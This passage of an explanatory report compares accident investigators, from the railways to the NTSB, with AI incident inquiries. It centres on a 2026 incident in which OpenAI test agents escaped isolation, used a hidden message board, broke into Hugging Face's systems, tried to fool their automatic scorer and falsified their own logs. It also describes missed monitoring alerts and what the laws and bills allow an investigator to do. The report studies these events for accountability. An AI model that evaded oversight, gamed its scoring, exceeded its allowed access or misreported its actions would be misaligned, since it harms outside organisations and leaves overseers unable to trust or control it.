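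When the software did recognise an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system braked hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

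Under Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, it needed nearly 140 feet to stop from 44 miles an hour, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. With 1.2 seconds left, it was only about 75 feet away. The one-second delay therefore did not by itself make the collision unavoidable, although earlier braking would have reduced the speed of impact. The more important failure was in the preceding four seconds, when the software had detected her but kept discarding the evidence of where she was going.

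The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could detect pedestrians and brake, but Uber disabled it during automated driving because its radar might interfere with Uber's own.

The investigators could reach these findings without knowing why the software confused a woman wheeling a bicycle with a vehicle. They could see each classification and what the system did with it, which was enough to identify several bad design decisions. Uber could correct those decisions even if the software still misidentified some objects.

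### How Uber managed the risk

The investigators also asked why so much had depended on one employee's attention. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The operator in the Tempe crash had driven the same route 73 times, and she looked at her phone 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that nearly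 always works.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. At Clayton Tunnel in 1861, Tyler had put the company's system first and the signalmen's mistakes second. The order matters less here, because most of the NTSB's findings were about Uber. But prosecutors, much as at Walton Junction, charged the operator and not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

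Uber changed its system long before the report came out. It stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and when it resumed that December, it put two people in each car again and left the Volvo's own braking system on. The new software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. Uber simulated the crash with a version of this software and found that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact and would not have hit the pedestrian. The result is credible because the corrections were simple, but Uber was testing its own software.

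The NTSB's meetings with Uber during the inquiry may have contributed to the changes, as may the company's internal review and the outside review it commissioned. Arizona's suspension of Uber's permission to test and the woman's death may also have contributed. Eleven months after testing resumed, the NTSB published its recommendation that Uber finish a safety management system it was already planning.

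### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB asked for more in its recommendations to governments. Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* and its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, give the later status of those recommendations.

| Recipient | What the NTSB recommended | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | Finish its safety management system | Closed, April 2024 |
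| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Urge states to review developers' safety plans before allowing tests | Closed, December 2020 |
| Arizona | Require such plans and set up an expert group to review them | Open, awaiting a response |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Require safety self-assessments from developers and evaluate them | Open, response unacceptable |

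Another developer had bought Uber's unit before the NTSB closed that recommendation, so the closing date is weak evidence that Uber finished the work. The association could only pass advice to the states. Of the recipients, only Arizona and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, could compel developers to act, and neither had satisfied the NTSB after more than six years.

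In a safety self-assessment, a developer explains how it keeps its system safe. NHTSA encouraged developers to publish these assessments but did not require it. Only 16 had done so by November 2019, according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019), and an NTSB investigator said some of the assessments "read like marketing brochures".

NHTSA (2020) replied 86 days after the NTSB notified it. It wrote that developers did not agree on how to judge such information, and that the voluntary approach was "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It asked the NTSB to grade this reply as acceptable, but the NTSB did not.

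The reply resembles the Board of Trade's defence after the Tay Bridge collapsed, that an inspector could not impose a rule the profession had not yet accepted. It is a reasonable answer to the recommendation that NHTSA evaluate the assessments, but a poor one to the recommendation that developers submit them, because a regulator can collect information before anyone agrees how to score it. Parliament, for example, collected signalling returns from 1873, before it decided what to require.

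Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. But it was slow to write safety rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), it had proposed several rules on automated vehicle technology and completed one.

### Waymo and the school buses

The NTSB is now investigating Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's system then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.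 Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has since added another Austin incident, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. It is also examining a collision in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that on 23 January a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out between stopped cars near a school. The car had been travelling at 17 miles an hour and braked before the impact. The girl had minor injuries.

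NHTSA can press a company to recall vehicles. In the school bus case, it opened an inquiry in October 2025, and less than eight weeks later Waymo notified the agency of a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars. But the problem continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update.

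The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but the Austin case suggests that a quick software fix might not be enough, because a remote worker had given the car the wrong answer. Investigators who take longer are more likely to examine how Waymo trains these workers and what they can see. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo could change its software many times before then, so an investigator in this field needs to publish urgent findings early.

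Waymo is a party to both inquiries, as Uber was to the one in Tempe. The NTSB makes companies parties because they know their own equipment best, but this also lets them take part in investigating their own conduct.

Investigators also depend on what a vehicle records, because they cannot subpoena data that was never recorded. Uber's test car kept detailed logs because its engineers needed them. Ordinary cars with partial automation, which steer and control their speed while the driver watches, have no common standard for recording data. NTSB blames the Department of Transportation and NHTSA for failing to set one and says this hinders crash investigations. After fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, NTSB also found that Ford had no way to learn of all the crashes it was supposed to report. In 2026 NTSB recommended that NHTSA require such cars to record more data and notify their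 manufacturers of reportable crashes.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government tried a similar approach to computer security with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in 2021 and the Department of Homeland Security set up the next year. Its members were officials and private experts, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*. The private members knew the industry well, but some worked for security companies that might gain or lose from a finding. The board could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

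Its best-known inquiry examined how hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023 to forge credentials and read the email of senior American officials. The board reported in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, and had been slow to correct a public statement suggesting that it knew. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board Sacked* (2025) calls the report "scathing". In June 2024, Microsoft's president told a congressional committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised.

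This was a good result for a board that could not compel anyone. Microsoft cooperated, but it had unusually strong reasons to, since the victims included government departments that were its customers. The inspecting officers also relied on cooperation before 1871, but they had power over new lines to encourage it, and the cyber board had no similar power.

By January 2025, the Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into major American telephone companies. In the first days of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members and told them they could reapply. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* says the decision derailed the Salt Typhoon inquiry.

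### Why two bodies lasted

| | RAIB | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Parliament | Act of Congress | Presidential order |
| Funding | Department for Transport | Its own budget from Congress | Department of Homeland Security |
| Can require evidence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who must reply to recommendations | The rail regulator | The Secretary of Transportation | Nobody |
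| In operation | Since 2005 | Since 1967 | 2022 to January 2025 |

It is impossible to separate these features completely with only one short-lived body to compare. The legal basis is the most convincing explanation for why the cyber board disappeared. A department could dismiss the board's members in a day, whereas abolishing the RAIB or the NTSB would take legislation. Funding probably matters less, since the RAIB also gets its money from a government department and has lasted more than twenty years.

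Compulsory access and a duty to reply affect what an investigator can achieve more than how long it survives. If Microsoft had refused to cooperate, the cyber board could have done little except report the refusal. A duty to reply would have put each company's or agency's reasons on record, as it did with NHTSA after Tempe, though it did not make NHTSA agree. Arizona had no such duty, and the NTSB still listed its response as awaited in 2026.

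Even a statute does not guarantee that a body can keep working. In the same weeks of 2025 the administration fired the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that Congress had established to oversee counterterrorism programmes. The agency still existed, but without a quorum it could not issue a report as a board. According to Brookings, only the board's staff or its one remaining member could publish findings on a surveillance inquiry it had already begun.

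## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and who investigated it

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No country had an equivalent of the RAIB or the NTSB for AI, so outsiders had to rely on what the two companies chose to publish and, later, on a report by three researchers whom OpenAI let in for six days.

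### What happened

An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, running programs and acting on the results. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards used in its public products because they would have hidden the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and stay off the internet, but they found ways to exchange messages and go online. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

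About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The agents' instructions were to solve ExploitGym tasks, with no mention of attacking anyone.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In a longer technical report, OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. They also changed one private repository, but the change never reached a released product.

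Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. It had not yet worked out whether the attack had reached customers' data.

### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face published first, on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, and it had a log of more than 17,000 events. But it did not know which model the system used or who was running it.

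Its staff needed AI to read such a long log. They first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the material because it looked like an attack. They then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking on its own data. Two days later, OpenAI staff stopped the ExploitGym runs after an alert about odd activity in the company's research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry. OpenAI's responsibility is the best-supported fact in the case because each company held evidence that matched the other's.

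OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. It wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team discovered it on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's report and about six days after the intrusion ended. OpenAI did not mention any earlier warnings.

Outside writers then tried to work out what had happened. On 22 July the programmer Simon Willison had three documents: a May paper describing ExploitGym and a statement from each company. A week later OpenAI added that the agents had used accounts on four other services. It had called the main model "pre-release" but now said it had never intended to release it.

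Hugging Face published its own technical account at about the same time. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. Reporters could compare dates in this way, but they had few records beyond those the companies had released. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the companies' corrections were not a failure, provided that the companies dated them and did not silently change their claims.

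The most important disclosures came last, on 26 August, when OpenAI revealed that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert on 5 July led responders to evidence that agents had taken administrator control of that service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed signs.

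| Event | Date | Public by | Disclosed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees message board and internet use | Late May | 26 August | OpenAI |
| First alert; the test continues | 27 June | 26 August | OpenAI |
| Second alert; OpenAI repairs the service | 5 July | 26 August | OpenAI |
| Agents inside Hugging Face's systems | 11 to 13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI links its models to the intrusion | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI |

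The public learned of the harm within days, but learned of the warnings only after seven weeks to three months. Anyone who read only the July statements could have thought that OpenAI's precautions had failed without warning.

OpenAI's own account is the only evidence for the warnings, and for its statements that it has locked the main model away and that its customers' data was unaffected. Its account of the warnings is easy to believe, because a company has little reason to invent evidence against itself. Its more flattering claims need more caution. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had also used hindsight from the incident to improve how its monitors detect this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, its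 success on the same incident is weak evidence of how it would do on a different one.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, soon disclosed something similar, so the public again learned of the problem from the developer. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that, by Anthropic's own account, its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings and was published on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit to its premises, then invited the investigators back twice. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access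 to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

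They also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents broke in to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI calculated that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Guarding the answers more closely would therefore not have removed the agents' reason to cheat, but removing the impossible tasks, or training agents to give up on them, might have.

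OpenAI pointed out that some agents "walked away" from the message board, but the outside figures show that more than 90% of the 533 agents active there as the attack accelerated quickly joined in.

To test whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity that week. This check would have exposed a large gap in the transcripts, but not a gap in the message board records, because OpenAI had supplied both.

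Some of the records were also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the log show a different action from the one they took. The researchers found only small, obvious trials of this, but could not rule out better-hidden ones. Victorian inspectors also met witnesses who lied, but they did not have to consider whether a broken rail had altered the evidence of how it broke.

Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of it. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

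The agreed scope was a more serious limitation. OpenAI set the dates, and the researchers agreed to answer seven questions, nearly all about the models and what the agents did. The questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were adequate. At Brockley Whins, Colonel Yolland had asked why the management let safety depend on one railwayman. The equivalent question here was why OpenAI had let safety depend on the isolation of its test environment after several signs that the isolation was failing. The researchers had agreed to leave that question to OpenAI.

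OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report beyond the terms of the engagement. The researchers kept the right to say whether a removal was important, and they marked one that concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood had tested that monitoring for three weeks, again by agreement.

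### What the authorities did

Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". A criminal inquiry might not explain why the precautions had failed.

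On 23 July two members of Congress introduced a bill that named the incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's reporting requirement would not cover events during structured testing, so it might not have applied to this incident. There is no public record of an American or British government inquiry into the causes.

The European Commission went further, though slowly. Its officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 2 August, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies.

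By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's scientific panel, a group of outside experts, held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control.

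Almost three months after OpenAI's first statement, the Commission was still asking, among other things, whether the agents had affected any organisation based in the EU. OpenAI's technical report refers to one affected company only as "Organization 1", which would not have helped the Commission find out.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, to open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

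### The inspecting officer's steps

Several bodies in 2026 took some of the steps of a Victorian accident inquiry, but none took them all.

| Step | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | Its own systems | OpenAI's premises, by invitation | None reported |
| Question staff | Its own | Nine OpenAI researchers, by consent | Written questions to the companies |
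| Obtain records | Its own logs | Whatever OpenAI agreed to supply | Can demand them |
| Test | Its own systems | Could not run the main model | None reported |
| Publish | Yes | Yes, after OpenAI's review | No findings by 6 December |

METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's cooperation, as railway inspectors before 1871 depended on the cooperation of railway companies. The inspectors could enter a railway without permission, but the researchers needed OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI decided how long they stayed.

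The Commission has the stronger legal position, since it can demand information and model access, and can fine a company that refuses, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. But by early December, its only reported use of those powers was to ask for information. It had published nothing that would help another developer avoid the same accident.

The voluntary inquiry published its report 44 days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended, within the range of 9 to 59 days for the four Victorian reports compared earlier. It was quick partly because OpenAI wanted the work done and had already gathered much of the evidence.

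Testing was the weakest step. OpenAI had kept the main model's files, so investigators could in principle have run an experiment like Hutchinson's re-run of the Armagh excursion. They could have given the model only solvable tasks, or removed the message board, to see whether it still tried to break out. But OpenAI had blocked access to the model and told the researchers that its own staff could not use it either. It had good safety reasons for doing so, but outsiders had to infer causes from the records.

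OpenAI found in its own tests that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This suggests that the stripped-down test conditions contributed a great deal to this behavior. METR and Redwood did not check the result because safeguards were outside their scope.

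OpenAI made changes without being ordered to. It paused one kind of training on the models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It also began requiring monitoring of agents' written reasoning in tests like this one. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

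Whether that rule would have stopped the test on 27 June depends on how severe OpenAI would have judged that day's alert. Those who responded to it already knew that agents had turned an internal service into a message board. OpenAI says the leaders handling the more serious alert on 5 July did not understand this, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, or whom they told. An inspector with the powers granted in 1871 could have summoned the staff and demanded their messages. After Abbots Ripton, the public could learn why the signalman at Holme had misread the first sign of trouble. OpenAI was still reviewing its handling of the early warnings when it published its report.

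## What laws and bills let an AI investigator do

By 1889 Parliament had given the Board of Trade and its inspectors seven useful powers. They received notice of accidents and could enter railway premises, question staff, demand documents, examine equipment and publish their findings. The Board could also order certain changes. No AI law in force in December 2026 gives anyone all seven powers, though the EU's comes closest. American state laws provide for notice and little else, and stronger American powers exist only in bills before Congress.

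### The European Union

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and has taken effect in stages. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Providers of these models must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious property damage or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a model's escape that caused no such harm would not obviously count.

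*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a voluntary code of practice that gives providers detailed guidance on meeting their legal duties. A provider that signs the code promises a first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It also promises updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

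These reports must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. The company that had the accident therefore writes the first account of why it happened, as the railway's own officials did after the Lewisham collision of 1857.

The Commission can check the provider's account by demanding documents and information, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce those demands. It can also evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, through the model's programming interface or source code. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

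The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not let the Commission enter a developer's offices or summon its engineers, and they do not require it to publish the cause of an incident. The rules may differ for finished products. EU product law lets market surveillance authorities enter business premises, and according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), changes approved in June 2026 clarified the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. An inspector might therefore be able to enter a developer's premises to investigate a chatbot on sale, but not to investigate an unreleased research model, which is what most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on.

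National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, an arrangement that Gardhouse and colleagues expect AI agents to strain. When one company builds an agent on another's model, it can be unclear which regulator should act. That could delay an inquiry in its first days, when the evidence is freshest.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

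SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably not have counted as a loss of control. The agents' false log entries might have counted as deception, although OpenAI could have argued that they did not make a catastrophe more likely.

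New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's legislature passed a third frontier bill, SB 315, in 2026. The sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act list all three among the state laws it would override.

These Acts give neither the California office nor the New York one a right to enter a developer's premises, question its staff or test its model. The state attorneys general can sue for penalties and have general powers to investigate suspected breaches of the law. But such an investigation would be about whether the developer had broken the Act. A developer that followed its own published safety rules and reported on time may not have broken it, just as the railroad in the Revere collision of 1871 had broken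 no law.

The public will learn little from California's reports. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only a yearly summary that does not identify the developers.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its subjects ranged from workforce training to international standards. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925.

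That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They would have to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened. The bill's definition of such an incident resembles California's but omits the injury condition, so any loss of control would count. The bill does not define loss of control, so a developer could argue that a model that broke out of a test had not escaped control in the sense Congress meant.

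This uncertainty would have mattered in July. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found evidence that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If that counted as a loss of control, OpenAI's report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. If the deadline ran only from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the break-in, the report would have been due two days after the company's public statement. Even an early report might have changed nothing, because the bill requires the Under Secretary to review each developer's report but not to act on it.

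Critics have said that the bill creates an office to receive reports but gives it no power to investigate them, and the text largely supports this criticism. Receiving a report does not authorize the Under Secretary to issue a subpoena, enter an office, question an engineer or demand logs. Unless later regulations require more, a report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

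However, the critics overlook an indirect route through outside assessors. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. Only about five companies are that big. The organisation would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and a developer that refused could be fined up to $1 million a day. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, then ask to see the full report and the material behind it.

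That would be much better access than METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI. But the assessor's job would be to judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, which is related to finding the cause of one accident but different from it. The assessor might also have approved those precautions itself. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already identified the weakness and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. It would therefore have a strong reason to find that the developer had ignored its advice. The Board of Trade had a similar conflict of interest when it judged its own inspection of the Tay Bridge.

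The bill would require the developer to say, within 14 days of a regular assessment, what it was doing about each recommended correction. The assessor would then have a week to judge whether that was enough. The 14-day deadline is much shorter than the 90 days allowed for answering the NTSB, but the developer could still decline to make a correction.

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, this means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, renewable after a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

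This power differs from the one Parliament created in 1889, which let the Board of Trade order a company to install the block system on its lines before the next collision. The Secretary of Commerce could stop a dangerous model and describe the corrections needed to lift the order, but could not use section 8 to make every developer adopt a safeguard that one accident had shown was needed. The Under Secretary could come closer to this by setting minimum requirements for developers' written safety frameworks.

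LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that, by mid-September, none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

### Two bills with subpoenas

A month before the FRONTIER Act, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require developers to tell the Secretary of Commerce within seven days about attempts to evade oversight, thefts of weights and newly discovered dangerous capabilities. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck or someone outside the company prevented serious harm. The AI Incident Database's editors use almost the same test.

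The bill would let the Secretary issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony, inspect records and conduct investigations. These powers resemble those in the Act of 1871, but the Secretary could use them only to enforce the duty to report. Enforcing that duty might still reveal a good deal, because a report must include any known safeguard failure or other cause, and the Secretary could question engineers to check that the report was complete. But the developer need only report what it knows. If it never investigated why a safeguard failed, the Secretary could not use the bill to find out.

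In return, the bill would stop anyone from using a report as evidence against the company that sent it. It would also stop governments from using the information to regulate that company, except to deal with a risk to national security or public safety or to enforce the reporting duty itself. An injured person could still sue using evidence obtained elsewhere. Parliament made a similar bargain in 1842, when it kept railway companies' accident returns out of court. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, and it has had no recorded vote since.

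Moran also joined Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, in introducing the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. As written, it would grant the broadest investigative powers of the three. The Department of Homeland Security could take sworn testimony, demand documents and conduct investigations, and these powers would not be limited to reporting offences. After an incident, it could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

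A company that received such an order would also have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the data recorded while it was running. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the purpose is to learn from failures. Of the three bills, only this one directly addresses the main weakness of the July inquiry, which was that outsiders could not run the model that had done most of the damage. But the duty begins only when the company receives an order, and by then it may have deleted or overwritten logs. Preservation should start when the developer discovers the incident, as it would at the scene of a derailment.

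The bill excludes structured testing from both the duty to report and the power to give orders. If that exclusion covered ExploitGym, the department could not have issued an order in July even if the bill had been law. Yet *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to that incident. The bill had no recorded committee vote either.

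### The powers side by side

The table leaves out the general powers of police, prosecutors and attorneys general. "Assessor" means the verification organisation that a very large developer would hire under the FRONTIER Act.

| Law or bill | Notice | Enter premises | Question staff | Documents and logs | Examine the model | Publication | Order changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway Act of 1871 | Earliest post, or telegraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (machinery) | Every report | No |
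| Railway Act of 1889 | As in 1871 | As in 1871 | As in 1871 | As in 1871 | As in 1871 | As in 1871 | Three named safeguards |
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | 2 to 15 days | Not for models | No | Yes | Yes | No duty to publish causes | Yes |
| SB 53, California (in force) | 15 days | No | No | No | No | Yearly summary | No |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | 72 hours | No | No | No | No | Yearly report | No |
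| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | No | Assessor | Assessor | Assessor | Redacted assessments | In an emergency |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | No | To enforce reporting | To enforce reporting | No | No | To enforce reporting |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days | To check an order | Yes | Yes | Weights kept after an order | Report to Congress | After an incident |

The sharpest difference from the railways is in the publication column. The Board of Trade had to publish every inquiry report, but the AI laws and bills mostly keep incident information inside government. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give Congress and the President an annual summary of incidents, without names, starting no later than January 2028. An engineer at another company could not learn from such a summary which safeguard had failed or how to fix it.

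A Senate bill published in July would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to help test frontier models before their public release (U.S. Senate, 2026). The board would approve new models, much as an inspecting officer approved new railway lines, rather than investigate accidents.

### Three designs for an investigator

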